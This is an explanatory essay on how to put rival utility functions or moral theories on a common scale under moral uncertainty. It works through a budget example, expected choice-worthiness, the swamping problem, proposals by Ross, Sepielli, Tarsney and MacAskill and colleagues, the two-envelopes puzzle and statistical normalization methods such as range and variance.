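# Putting rival utility functions on a common scale, and what happens when one of them claims vast stakes

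## Why the answer depends on the units of each utility function

Intertheoretic comparison means comparing the size of a difference in value on one theory with the size of a difference in value on another. Any person, government or machine that must act while unsure which theory of value is right faces this task. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know every relevant fact, including that the tax will make people now alive somewhat poorer and will, on balance, make future people better off. They do not know how to weigh one group against the other, and more climate science would not resolve that uncertainty.

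An agent that is unsure which utility function or moral theory is right can choose by expected value. It treats each candidate as a value hypothesis and gives it a credence, which is the probability that the hypothesis is right. For each option, it multiplies the value on each hypothesis by that hypothesis's credence and adds the products. It then picks the option with the largest total. But the values come from different theories and may not share a unit. A length in metres added to a length in feet gives a meaningless number unless one is first converted into the other. The conversion rate between metres and feet is well known, but it is hard to say what a conversion rate between two theories of value would even be.

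### What preferences fix and what they leave open

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given the act. Most decision theorists today take utilities to measure preference, but the philosopher John Broome takes them to measure how good outcomes objectively are, which is closer to what a moral theory supplies. The mathematics is the same on both interpretations.

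Utilities must represent more than the order of outcomes from best to worst. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice changes because the ratio between the two steps changes from equal steps to an upper step twice the size of the lower one.

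John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such ratios out of preferences alone. Their theorem starts from an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning prospects that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, and puts four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
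- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side the agent prefers.

For any agent that meets all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery just as the agent does. The proof constructs this function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

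The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. Had the builder put 32 and 212 at the two ends, every number in between would have shifted and stretched to match, and the new function would rank every lottery exactly as the old one did. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. No other function does, because once two outcomes have their numbers, the agent's points of indifference determine the rest. Celsius and Fahrenheit are likewise two equally good choices of zero and degree. The multiplier a sets the size of the function's unit, which is its scale.

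Some moral theories only rank options, so they have no expected value to compute. On the reading of Immanuel Kant's ethics that MacAskill and colleagues find plausible, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to say that the first gap is larger or smaller than the second. The problem of units arises even between two theories that do supply ratios of differences in value.

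### A town and a thousand lives

An agent has a budget to spend and is unsure what the budget should achieve. On hypothesis L, what matters is how well the budget meets one town's needs, on a scale from 0 to 10. On hypothesis T, what matters is the total number of happy lives the budget adds to the world. The agent has credence 0.95 in L and 0.05 in T. It can spend everything on the town (Serve), spend everything on making new happy lives possible elsewhere (Expand), or divide the money between the two (Mix).

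| Option | Value on L | Value on T | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Mix | 8 | 400 | 27.6 |
| Expand | 0 | 1000 | 50 |

Expand wins by a wide margin, even though the agent is 95 per cent sure of a hypothesis on which Expand is the worst option.

The rule behind the last column has a name in moral philosophy. Philosophers there speak of an option's choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory, where a decision theorist would speak of utility. For theories with credences p₁, p₂ and so on, and choice-worthiness functions u₁, u₂ and so on, the expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

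p₁·u₁(A) + p₂·u₂(A) + …

and maximizing expected choice-worthiness, or MEC, means choosing an option for which this sum is highest.

An agent could avoid any question about units by acting only on L, its likeliest hypothesis, instead of using a sum. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. They imagine a doctor with credence one half that the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal and one half that it does not matter at all. She has three treatments to choose from. Two of them are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. If she follows either view, she has an even chance of doing something terrible, so the sensible choice is the third treatment. A rule that always picks the best option on some single theory cannot select it.

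They argue that doubt about morality should be treated like any other doubt, for which the standard rule is to maximize an expectation. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if all moral truths are necessary. The thousandth digit of π is necessary too, but a person who has not worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that yields a dollar if the digit is 7. They also describe a woman who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the sense that matters morally, and who cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to do a lot of work to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be odd.

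These arguments favour MEC when theories share a unit, and the book defends plain MEC only in that case. Such theories are "unit-comparable", which means that a difference on one can be expressed as a multiple of a difference on the other. Broome told one of the three philosophers that the lack of such comparisons was "devastating" for accounts of decision under moral uncertainty, and Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal". The three philosophers disagree, and much of their book is an attempt to say what an agent should do without such comparisons.

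In the town example, nothing fixes how the units of L compare with the units of T. Someone who is certain of L and meets the four conditions is indifferent between Mix for sure and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Serve and a 20 per cent chance of Expand. Someone who meets them but is certain of T is indifferent between Mix for sure and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Expand and a 60 per cent chance of Serve. The two people also rank the three options in opposite orders. As far as preferences over these options go, L and T contain only these two orderings and the figures 0.8 and 0.4. These don't determine whether ten points on L amount to more or less than a thousand lives on T, so the entries 10 and 1000 in the table can't be compared just because both are numbers.

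### The constant drops out and the multiplier does not

One of the two freedoms the theorem leaves, adding a constant to a utility function, is harmless. Suppose the agent decides to include in T's values the 500 happy lives that already exist, whichever option it chooses. Every value on T rises by 500, so every weighted sum rises by 0.05 × 500 = 25, and the totals become 34.5, 52.6 and 75. The gaps between the options do not change. In general, adding b to a function with credence p adds p·b to the sum for every option, so the ranking stays the same, provided the agent's choice does not itself alter its credences.

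Changing the multiplier, however, can change which option wins. If the agent multiplies T by s before adding, the sums are 9.5 for Serve, 7.6 + 20s for Mix and 50s for Expand. Moving from Serve to Mix loses 2 points on L, which is 1.9 after weighting, and gains 20s, so it raises the sum once s passes 1.9/20 = 0.095. Moving from Mix to Expand loses another 8 points, or 7.6 after weighting, and gains 30s, so it raises the sum once s passes 7.6/30, or about 0.253. Serve therefore wins below 0.095, Mix wins between 0.095 and about 0.253, and Expand wins above that.

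A change in s can be as innocent as a change in how a clerk tallies lives:

| Unit in which T counts lives | s | Serve | Mix | Expand | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lives | 1 | 9.5 | 27.6 | 50 | Expand |
| Tens | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 5 | Mix |
| Dozens | about 0.083 | 9.5 | 9.27 | 4.17 | Serve |

All three versions of T express the same preferences over every option and every gamble, so an agent certain of T would behave the same way whichever it used. But an agent only 5 per cent sure of T chooses a different option under each version. Even switching the unit between tens and dozens changes its choice.

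We can think of s as a rate of exchange. At s = 1, one extra happy life on T counts for as much as one point on the town's ten-point scale on L, so meeting the town's needs in full counts for as much as ten new lives. At s = 0.095 it counts for as much as about 105 lives, and at s = 0.253, about 39. Someone who thinks the right number of lives is above 105 should want the agent to Serve; someone who thinks it is below 39 should want it to Expand. Choosing s is a substantive judgement about value, if there is anything for such a judgement to be right or wrong about, and neither L nor T contains that judgement.

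### A change of scale works like a change of credence

The multiplier and the credence enter the sum only as a product, so the agent could get the same effect by altering either one. The proof takes a line. Let p be the credence in T and Z = (1 − p) + p·s; then

(1 − p)·L + p·s·T = Z·[ ((1 − p)/Z)·L + (p·s/Z)·T ],

and since Z is positive, the left side and the bracket rank all options alike.

The weights in the bracket add up to 1. They are the credences of an agent that leaves T in its original unit, multiplies its credence in T by s, and then renormalizes by dividing both weights by their sum. The same method works for any number of hypotheses.

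The relation is simpler still in terms of odds, because multiplying T by s multiplies the agent's odds on T by s. Those odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Counting lives in tens is thus equivalent to cutting the odds to 1 to 190, a credence of about 0.005, and multiplying T by 19 is equivalent to raising the credence to one half. With lives counted singly, Serve would win only if the agent's credence in T were below about 0.5 per cent, and Expand would win at any credence above about 1.3 per cent. The agent's credence is 5 per cent, so Expand wins. Counting lives in dozens is equivalent to lowering that credence to about 0.4 per cent, so Serve wins instead.

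An observer who sees such an agent choose Mix can infer that the product of its odds on T and its scale for T lies between 0.005 and about 0.0133, but cannot infer the odds or the scale separately. An agent that finds T quite likely and gives each life little weight acts exactly like one that finds T very unlikely and gives each life great weight, provided the product is the same. Their responses to evidence do not distinguish them either, because evidence that is three times as probable if T is true as it is if L is true triples the odds on T, and therefore the product, for both agents.

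The choice of units also matters to the complaint that a hypothesis has more influence than its credence warrants. That complaint requires some view of the right value of s or of what a fair share of influence would be. With s = 1, the agent chooses Expand despite a credence of 0.95 in L. This alone doesn't show that T has too much influence, because s = 1 only reflects the units in which someone happened to write the two functions and is not a neutral point.

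### The parallel with comparing persons

Economists encountered the same problem much earlier, in interpersonal comparisons of utility. If a utility function only represents one person's preferences, no preference links Alice's scale to Bob's. An outcome with utility 10 for Alice need not match an outcome with utility 10 for Bob, just as an A in differential equations need not match an A in basket weaving, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison. A planner who wants to maximize the sum of their utilities must therefore choose the free multiplier between their scales, which their preferences don't determine.

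MacAskill and colleagues explicitly match theories to individuals, choice-worthiness functions to individual utility functions, and MEC to utilitarianism, the rule that ranks social states by the sum of everyone's utility. The analogy is attractive because economists and voting theorists have studied for decades what a group can decide when it can compare its members' utilities and when it cannot, and some of their results may carry over. MacAskill and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect in two ways. Each theory is weighted by the agent's credence in it, so a closer analogy is an election with weighted votes. An agent also typically divides their credence among theories that share a unit, theories that do not, and theories that only rank options, whereas social choice theorists usually assume the same kind of information about everybody.

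### How far the choice of unit can swing a real dispute

L and T are invented examples, but theories that people actually dispute behave the same way. Total utilitarianism judges a world by the sum of the welfare in it, and average utilitarianism by the welfare per person. To weight the two theories by credence and add them, someone has to decide in which world they agree about the size of differences. MacAskill and colleagues try two conventions. On the first, the theories agree in a world where the agent is the only person alive, since the sum and the average are the same number there. In a world of eight billion, an extra unit of welfare for one person then adds a full unit to the total but only an eight-billionth of a unit to the average, so total utilitarianism settles nearly every real decision about population. On the second, the theories agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. This multiplies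 the average view's numbers by 10¹⁰⁰ relative to the first convention, so average utilitarianism settles nearly every real decision, even though the agent's credences are the same. Moving one's credence from 0.3 to 0.4 after thinking longer about the merits of the two theories seems unlikely to matter beside a factor of that size.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on its author's work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, describes an agent in an otherwise empty universe that can create one person or a thousand. Under a naive weighted sum, total utilitarianism wins by default even if the agent thinks it very unlikely. The essay then adds an option to create ten thousand people and a theory that few people would take seriously, "exponential" utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by two to the power of its population. Two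 to the power of ten thousand has more than three thousand digits. A credence of one in 10¹⁰⁰ removes only a hundred of them, so the theory still decides what the agent does.

The essay concludes that the agent must normalize the functions before adding them, rescaling each by some rule so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. That seems right, since leaving the numbers alone is also a choice of scale, and usually an unconsidered one. But the essay does not say which rule to use. The agent could equalize the functions' ranges, their variances, or their values at some chosen pair of outcomes, and each rule gives its own s.

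An agent in this position therefore needs to answer two questions. The first is what sets s. It could be a scale that the theories really share, a statistical rule, or the choices people make. If nothing sets s, the agent will need a way to decide without it. The second question is what the agent should do if the stakes on one hypothesis are enormous for any plausible s. The stakes on T may become that large once the agent has enough resources to create trillions of lives instead of a thousand.

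## The view that rival value theories share a real scale

If the scale that links two value hypotheses is a matter of fact, an agent can try to discover it, as it might discover an object's mass. MacAskill and colleagues defend the view that it is, starting from things people ordinarily say. One example is that killing animals is a much worse wrong if they have rights in the way that humans do than if they don't. Another is that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now she thinks it's outrageous. Both statements compare the size of a wrong on one moral view with its size on another, and listeners understand them.

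The comparison is easiest when two views differ on a single point. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only human welfare, another counts the welfare of every sentient creature, and the two agree on what welfare is. The natural approach is to give a human life the same value on both views, which sets the scale for everything else. It would be odd to conclude that saving a human life matters less on the second view because animals matter too.

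Such remarks might be only about rank, which needs no unit that the two views share. Perhaps James, who calls extramarital sex a minor wrong, puts it near the 40th percentile of options, and Jane, who calls it an abomination, puts it near the 20th. But rank can't explain why the doctor who is unsure about chimpanzees should choose the treatment that is slightly wrong on both views, because her reason is the size of the wrong she might otherwise do.

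### The sceptics

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman deny that differences in value ever compare across theories, and Broome thinks they almost never do. One of their arguments appeals to cases. Christian Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes an agent who can kill one person to save five and who divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. If someone claims that she should kill once the number saved reaches seven, it is hard to imagine what could make seven the right threshold instead of six or twelve.

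Brian Hedden argues from swamping, where total or average utilitarianism settles nearly every choice. In his example, a policy raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average happiness. A naive sum favours the policy unless the agent is over 99.9999999916 per cent sure of average utilitarianism. Hedden concludes that no common unit for the two views solves the problem.

The most general argument is that units are arbitrary. If a moral theory is only an ordering of prospects, multiplying its utilities by any positive number leaves the theory unchanged, so nothing makes a unit on one theory larger or smaller than a unit on another.

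MacAskill and colleagues reply to the first two arguments. A hard case shows at most that some pairs of theories can't be compared, and other pairs are easy to compare. Against the swamping argument, they point to the first atomic test. Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere, and until physicists ruled it out, that hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value. Nobody would infer from this that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seems. The argument from arbitrary units is harder to dismiss. If it is sound, it rules out even the comparison between the two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over animals. We would then have to either reject the intuition that those two theories can be compared or accept that a moral theory includes more than an ordering.

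Sceptics also need some other rule for action. Gustafsson and Torpman favour acting on the theory in which one has most credence, and they count two theories as distinct unless the agent is certain that they will never imply different choices. Tarsney reports MacAskill's objection that an agent who divides her credence among many slightly different theories may have to follow one in which she has very little credence, even when she is nearly certain that another option is much better.

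### Inferring the scale from judgements about hedging

Jacob Ross, in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), proposed using what it is reasonable to do to infer how differences in value compare across theories. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in a theory on which option A is better and 0.9 in a theory on which B is better. If choosing A is still appropriate, the difference between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second.

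The method gives a definite number for the town and the new lives. Suppose that, on reflection, the agent with credence 0.05 in T finds Serve and Mix equally reasonable. Their weighted sums must then be equal, which puts s at 0.095. The agent can check this value against a second judgement. On that scale, Mix and Expand should become equally good when the credence in T reaches 8/65, about 12.3 per cent. If the agent would still refuse to Expand at a credence of 30 per cent, no single scale fits its judgements.

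The theorem from the previous section guarantees a common scale if the agent has preferences over gambles in which both the outcome and the correct hypothesis can vary, and those preferences meet the four conditions. One utility function then covers all pairs of outcome and hypothesis. One multiplier remains free, but it scales L and T equally, so it cannot change which option ranks highest.

Stefan Riedener and Broome both endorse Ross's account, and Riedener has defended a position of this kind called constructivism. On such a view, facts about how theories compare are built from facts about what it is reasonable to prefer when unsure between them, so nobody has to detect a hidden quantity of value.

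MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. They imagine Kate, who has credence 0.8 in common-sense views about spending her own money and 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong duties to relieve extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to donate, so by Ross's method the stakes on Singer's view must be at least four times as large. But donating seems appropriate because we already see that more is at stake on Singer's view. Tarsney adds that the method leaves unexplained why a particular number of units of value on one theory should equal a given wrong on another.

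A constructivist can reply that there was no earlier fact for Kate to see. But one agent may find Serve and Mix equally good at a credence of 5 per cent, and another at 1 per cent. Both can satisfy the four conditions perfectly, even though their scales differ by a factor of about five. To call one of them mistaken, the constructivist needs further standards of reasonable preference, and those standards would largely determine s.

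Andrew Sepielli suggested that two differences in value are equal if the agent is equally disposed to blame someone for choosing the worse option in each case. But a person might be less disposed to blame people if a very demanding theory were true, simply because its truth would depress her. It would be better to ask how much blame is fitting. Riedener objected that degrees of fitting blame also need ratios of their own. If those ratios come from gambles over which theory is true, the proposal becomes very similar to Ross's.

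### Matching theories on what they share

In an earlier proposal, from 2009, Sepielli uses rankings that two theories share. If both theories give the same ratio between the difference in value from option A to option B and the difference from B to option C, Sepielli treats each difference as the same size on both theories. Matching one difference in this way sets the common scale for all the others.

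The proposal gives different scales for different sets of options. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up years of life, with a prioritarian theory that gives more weight to benefits for the worse off by taking the square root of each person's years. Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years, and saving either girl gives her 9 more. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much as saving the first. The gain per girl is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds the gain to 0.5 and gets 18.) Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this inconsistency.

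If the options may include gambles, the same fault affects any two theories that really differ. Every theory that meets the four conditions puts a fifty-fifty gamble between Serve and Expand halfway between them in value. L and T therefore share that ratio, and Sepielli's rule makes the step from Serve to the gamble equal on both. But this step is a loss of 5 on L and a gain of 500 on T, so no positive multiplier can make the two equal.

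Tarsney looks for shared content instead of shared ratios, and he claims much less. His main example is Clara, who is certain that the right act is the one with the best consequences and that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure and an aestheton the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. Since Clara has no doubt about the value of pleasure, she can hold it fixed, and the expected value of an option is

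hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

With p = 0.7, an aestheton counts for 0.3 of a hedon. Theories with no value in common can also be compared if Clara has some credence in a third theory that includes the values of both. For example, a theory on which both pleasure and knowledge are good can link a pleasure-only theory to a knowledge-only one.

Such a bridge would settle the agent's choice about the town. Suppose the agent moves one percentage point of credence from L to a hypothesis B, on which the town's needs and new lives both matter and meeting the needs in full is worth 50 new lives. That makes s equal to 0.2. The credences are now 0.94 in L, 0.05 in T and 0.01 in B, and Mix has the highest sum, at 12.4, against 12 for Expand and 9.5 for Serve. The rate between L and T comes entirely from B, and it would be the same if the credence in B were one in a million. If that credence were zero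 and there were no other bridge, there would be no rate. It seems strange that so much should depend on a hypothesis the agent barely believes, and two bridges with different rates would conflict.

MacAskill and colleagues press the second point with the example of an agent who has equal credence in three theories. One hedon equals one unit of knowledge on the first, one unit of knowledge equals one aestheton on the second, and one aestheton equals two hedons on the third. If each good keeps its value across theories, a hedon is worth two hedons. Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value only when other things are equal, and that an agent with inconsistent exchange rates needs some belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the agent should have beliefs about such comparisons at all, which the sceptic denies.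 That is a fair objection to a complete theory of comparisons, but Tarsney's aim is more limited. He wants to show that Clara has a sensible way to hedge, which the sceptic's general argument would forbid.

Shared content can also limit a scale without fixing it exactly. Simone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. The second theory might raise the weight of the worse off or lower the weight of everyone else. If it has no deeper rationale that settles which, Tarsney thinks it plausible that the theory gives the worse off between one and two times their utilitarian weight. If her credences are equal, a benefit to someone below the threshold then counts for between 1.33 and 1.5 times the same benefit to someone above it. Simone knows what to do whenever the same option is best at every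 ratio in that range.

Tarsney calls a set of theories that compare in this way a "comparability class". He concedes that these classes may be few and small, but argues that difficulty comparing distant theories is no reason to give up hedging between close ones. People who think that duties to country and duties to family are incomparable don't conclude that investors should stop maximizing expected returns. An agent might weigh theories by expected value within each class, then use some other rule, such as a best guess, to choose between classes.

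### A scale that belongs to no theory

MacAskill and colleagues go further than Tarsney, arguing that two theories can rank every prospect identically and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie used to think that welfare matters in itself and that the welfare of her family and friends has extra value because of her ties to them. She then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might have decided that personal ties add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she might have decided that she stands in a valuable relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more. Her new view gives the same advice either way, but disappointment would be fitting in the first case and perhaps wonder in the second. If she also has credence 0.8 in a non-consequentialist theory, she should act on the utilitarian advice more often in the second case.

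If that is right, a theory contains more than an ordering, and the argument from arbitrary units fails. The three philosophers use the metaphysics of physical quantities to explain what else a theory contains. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass consist entirely of relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. These philosophers cannot distinguish our world from one in which everything has twice the mass. Others hold that each object has its own intrinsic mass, which explains the relations. In Brent Mundy's version of this second view, the basic relations hold between the mass properties themselves, which exist whether or not any object has them. The book treats choice-worthiness in the same way. An option would have one amount of it if L is true and another if T is true, and both amounts belong to a single scale that doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

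Sophie's case gives this only limited support. The two views she could move to differ in size only when measured against her original view, because each keeps a different part of it unchanged. Tarsney can explain that difference by shared content, without a free-standing scale. The metaphysics also requires moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and properties. Tarsney objected that people who believe a moral theory need not believe in intrinsic amounts of choice-worthiness. The book replies that its account holds only given a certain view of what value is, so theories that depend on a different view may remain incomparable with the rest.

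On this account T is a family of theories, one for every possible size of its unit, and the agent has to divide the 5 per cent credence in T among them. The book offers intuition and theoretical argument as guides, as in the rest of ethics. It is implausible, for example, that a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much on prioritarianism as on utilitarianism. Sophie should also change her beliefs no more than her reasons require. If L's unit is held fixed, the sum depends only on the average scale. If the agent gives equal credence to s = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the average is 0.275 and Expand wins. The smaller scale alone would favour Serve, but it adds little to the average.

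Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), tries to keep expected value while avoiding comparisons between theories. The agent thinks of value under a single description and spreads credence over hypotheses about how much of it there is, as one might with the weight of a parcel. These hypotheses are not theories, so no comparison between theories is needed. Ron Aboodi, in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), replies that comparisons can need justification even when they are not between theories. Someone unsure whether the suffering of fish is as bad in itself as human suffering must still decide whether human suffering has the same value on both possibilities. Aboodi thinks Carr's method can still be used, but does not think it avoids the need to justify such comparisons.

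### Two envelopes

The effect of choosing what to hold fixed is most striking when the exchange rate is uncertain. Suppose the agent thinks that one life on T is worth either 10 points on L or 0.1 of a point, with equal probability, whichever hypothesis is true. The expected worth of a life is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05 points. But a point on L is then worth either 0.1 of a life or 10 lives, so its expected worth is 5.05 lives, and each unit seems to be worth about five of the other.

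| Unit held fixed | Serve | Mix | Expand | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point on L | 9.5 | 108.6 | 252.5 | Expand |
| One life on T | 47.98 | 58.38 | 50 | Mix |

Both rows use the same credences and the same beliefs about the exchange rate.

The puzzle resembles an older one about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and a player picks one at random. Call the amount in it x. The other holds 2x or x/2 with equal chances, which averages 1.25x, so it seems that the player should switch, and then switch back for the same reason. Ackermans (2025) traces such arguments to three sources of error: a formal mistake such as equivocation, neglect of uncertainty or variation in the unit of measurement, and an invalid decision rule. The unit matters here because x varies. If the envelopes hold 10 and 20 dollars, x is 10 when the player would gain by switching and 20 when the player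 would lose, so the possible gain and loss are both 10 dollars.

With money, the player can go back to dollars. With a real scale of value, the agent could do the same, but it would have to know more than the exchange rate, because beliefs about the ratio alone cannot determine s. In each of the following three cases, the ratio of the size of a life on T to the size of a point on L is 10 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the point has size 1 and the life has size 10 or 0.1, s is 5.05. If the life has size 1 and the point has size 10 or 0.1, s is 1/5.05, or about 0.198. If either the point has size 1 and the life 10, or the point has size 10 and the life 1, their average sizes are equal and s is 1.

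Brian Tomasik examines the problem for animals in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. His example is a choice between sparing two elephants or one human from pain, and it uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human if every creature counts equally, but half as good if value is proportional to neuron count. If the two views are equally likely, the value of helping the elephants averages 1.25 times that of helping the human, and the value of helping the human also averages 1.25 times that of helping the elephants.

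Tomasik treats uncertainty about facts differently from uncertainty between utility functions. Suppose value is the number of neurons firing per second in certain pleasure centres, and scientists have measured this in humans but not in elephants. The human's happiness is then known to be 1, and that of two elephants is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1, and there is no reason to switch back to the human. If the uncertainty is instead between two utility functions, multiplying the one that favours humans by 1000 changes no preference it represents, but it changes the expected values to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik therefore advises against averaging moral weights at all. Someone who gives even odds to a chicken mattering two-thirds as much as a human or a tenth as much shouldn't settle on 0.38, because that figure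 depends on having fixed the human's value first. He would rather divide resources through a bargain between the two views.

Later writers on moral weights reply that much of this uncertainty is empirical. People know suffering from their own experience and can use it as the fixed unit. Suppose someone didn't know whether she was a human or an alien. Either way, she would know directly how bad her own stubbed toe was, so she could give it the same value in both cases and calculate from there. This works if she has a settled view of what makes suffering bad and is unsure only how much of it other creatures undergo. Tomasik is sceptical, answering that happiness and suffering do not come as numbers in nature and that we use numbers to express how much we care. The agent with the town and the new lives is in a harder position than either of them describes, because L and T disagree about what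 has value, and no experience of its own gives it a unit for both.

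## Range, variance and other statistical normalizations

An agent that finds no shared unit between L and T can still put them on a common scale using each function's own values. It measures how widely a function's values spread over some set of options, then divides the function by that spread. Every function then has a spread of 1, which sets an exchange rate between a life on T and a point on L. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord study such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020).

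The rules differ in how they measure spread. Take a reference set of options a₁ to aₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Let μ be the weighted mean of u's values over the set and m their weighted median. The six methods divide u by the following amounts:

- Range: max u − min u.
- Max-mean: max u − μ.
- Mean-min: μ − min u.
- Variance: the standard deviation σ = √(Σᵢ wᵢ·(u(aᵢ) − μ)²), which gives every function a variance of 1.
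- Mean absolute difference: Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ·|u(aᵢ) − u(aⱼ)|, the average gap between two options drawn at random.
- Mean absolute deviation from the median: Σᵢ wᵢ·|u(aᵢ) − m|.

A function that values all options equally has a spread of zero. The rules leave it alone, since it cannot affect the choice anyway.

Economists know range normalization as the zero-one rule, because it gives each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, the principle gives every theory's best available action the same degree of rightness, and does the same for every theory's worst. He likened this to an election that counts every ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the effect with two theories held at equal credence. One gives options A, B and C the values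 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100. C has the highest expected value at 50, and B has 49.5. Rescaling the second theory to the first theory's range changes its values to 0, 9 and 10, so B scores 9 and the other two score 5 each. B is nearly the best option on both theories, and C won only because the second theory's numbers were ten times as large.

Amartya Sen objected to the zero-one rule in 1970, arguing that one could just as fairly give the worst option 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. This is mean-min normalization when every function covers the same number of options. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) calls Lockhart's principle arbitrary and asks why it equalizes the maximum and the minimum rather than, for example, the mean and the maximum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the last three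 methods on the list and tried to show that the choice among all six need not be arbitrary.

In the town example, with the three options weighted equally, the methods give these results:

| Method | Spread of L | Spread of T | s | Choice at credences 0.95 and 0.05 | Choice at credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | Serve | Mix |
| Max-mean | 4 | 533.3 | 0.0075 | Serve | Serve and Mix tie |
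| Mean-min | 6 | 466.7 | 0.0129 | Serve | Mix |
| Variance | 4.32 | 411.0 | 0.0105 | Serve | Mix |
| Mean absolute difference | 4.44 | 444.4 | 0.01 | Serve | Mix |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 3.33 | 333.3 | 0.01 | Serve | Mix |

On every measure, T's spread is roughly a hundred times L's, so s is about 0.01, and meeting the town's needs in full counts as much as about a thousand new lives. At a credence of 0.05 in T, Serve wins by a wide margin. At 0.4, Mix wins for any s between 0.0075 and 0.02. The sums for Serve, Mix and Expand are then 6, 6.4 and 4 with range normalization, and 6, 6.48 and 4.21 with variance. Under range normalization, the agent moves from Serve to Mix once its credence in T passes one third, and from Mix to Expand once it passes four sevenths. The two methods that average absolute gaps agree exactly with range here only because there are three equally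 weighted options, and they give different results with larger sets.

### Describing a scale, overriding one or supplying one

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve, without choosing among them. It might describe how theories really compare. It might override a real comparison for the sake of fairness. For example, a planner could accept that a "utility monster" has far stronger preferences than anyone else and still shrink that person's scale, so that one person's wishes don't determine every policy. Finally, it might supply a scale where no real comparison exists, as range voting does by letting each voter score the candidates from 0 to 10.

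MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that have no real common scale, and they argue that no statistical rule describes real comparisons. Suppose the two utilitarians who differ only over animals are comparing three possible worlds, which are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The utilitarian who counts only humans might value them at 0, 100 and 100. The other, who counts an animal's life as half a human life, would value them at 0, 100 and 500. Range normalization turns the second set into 0, 20 and 100, so 100 humans are worth 20 on one theory and 100 on the other, although the two theories agree about humans.

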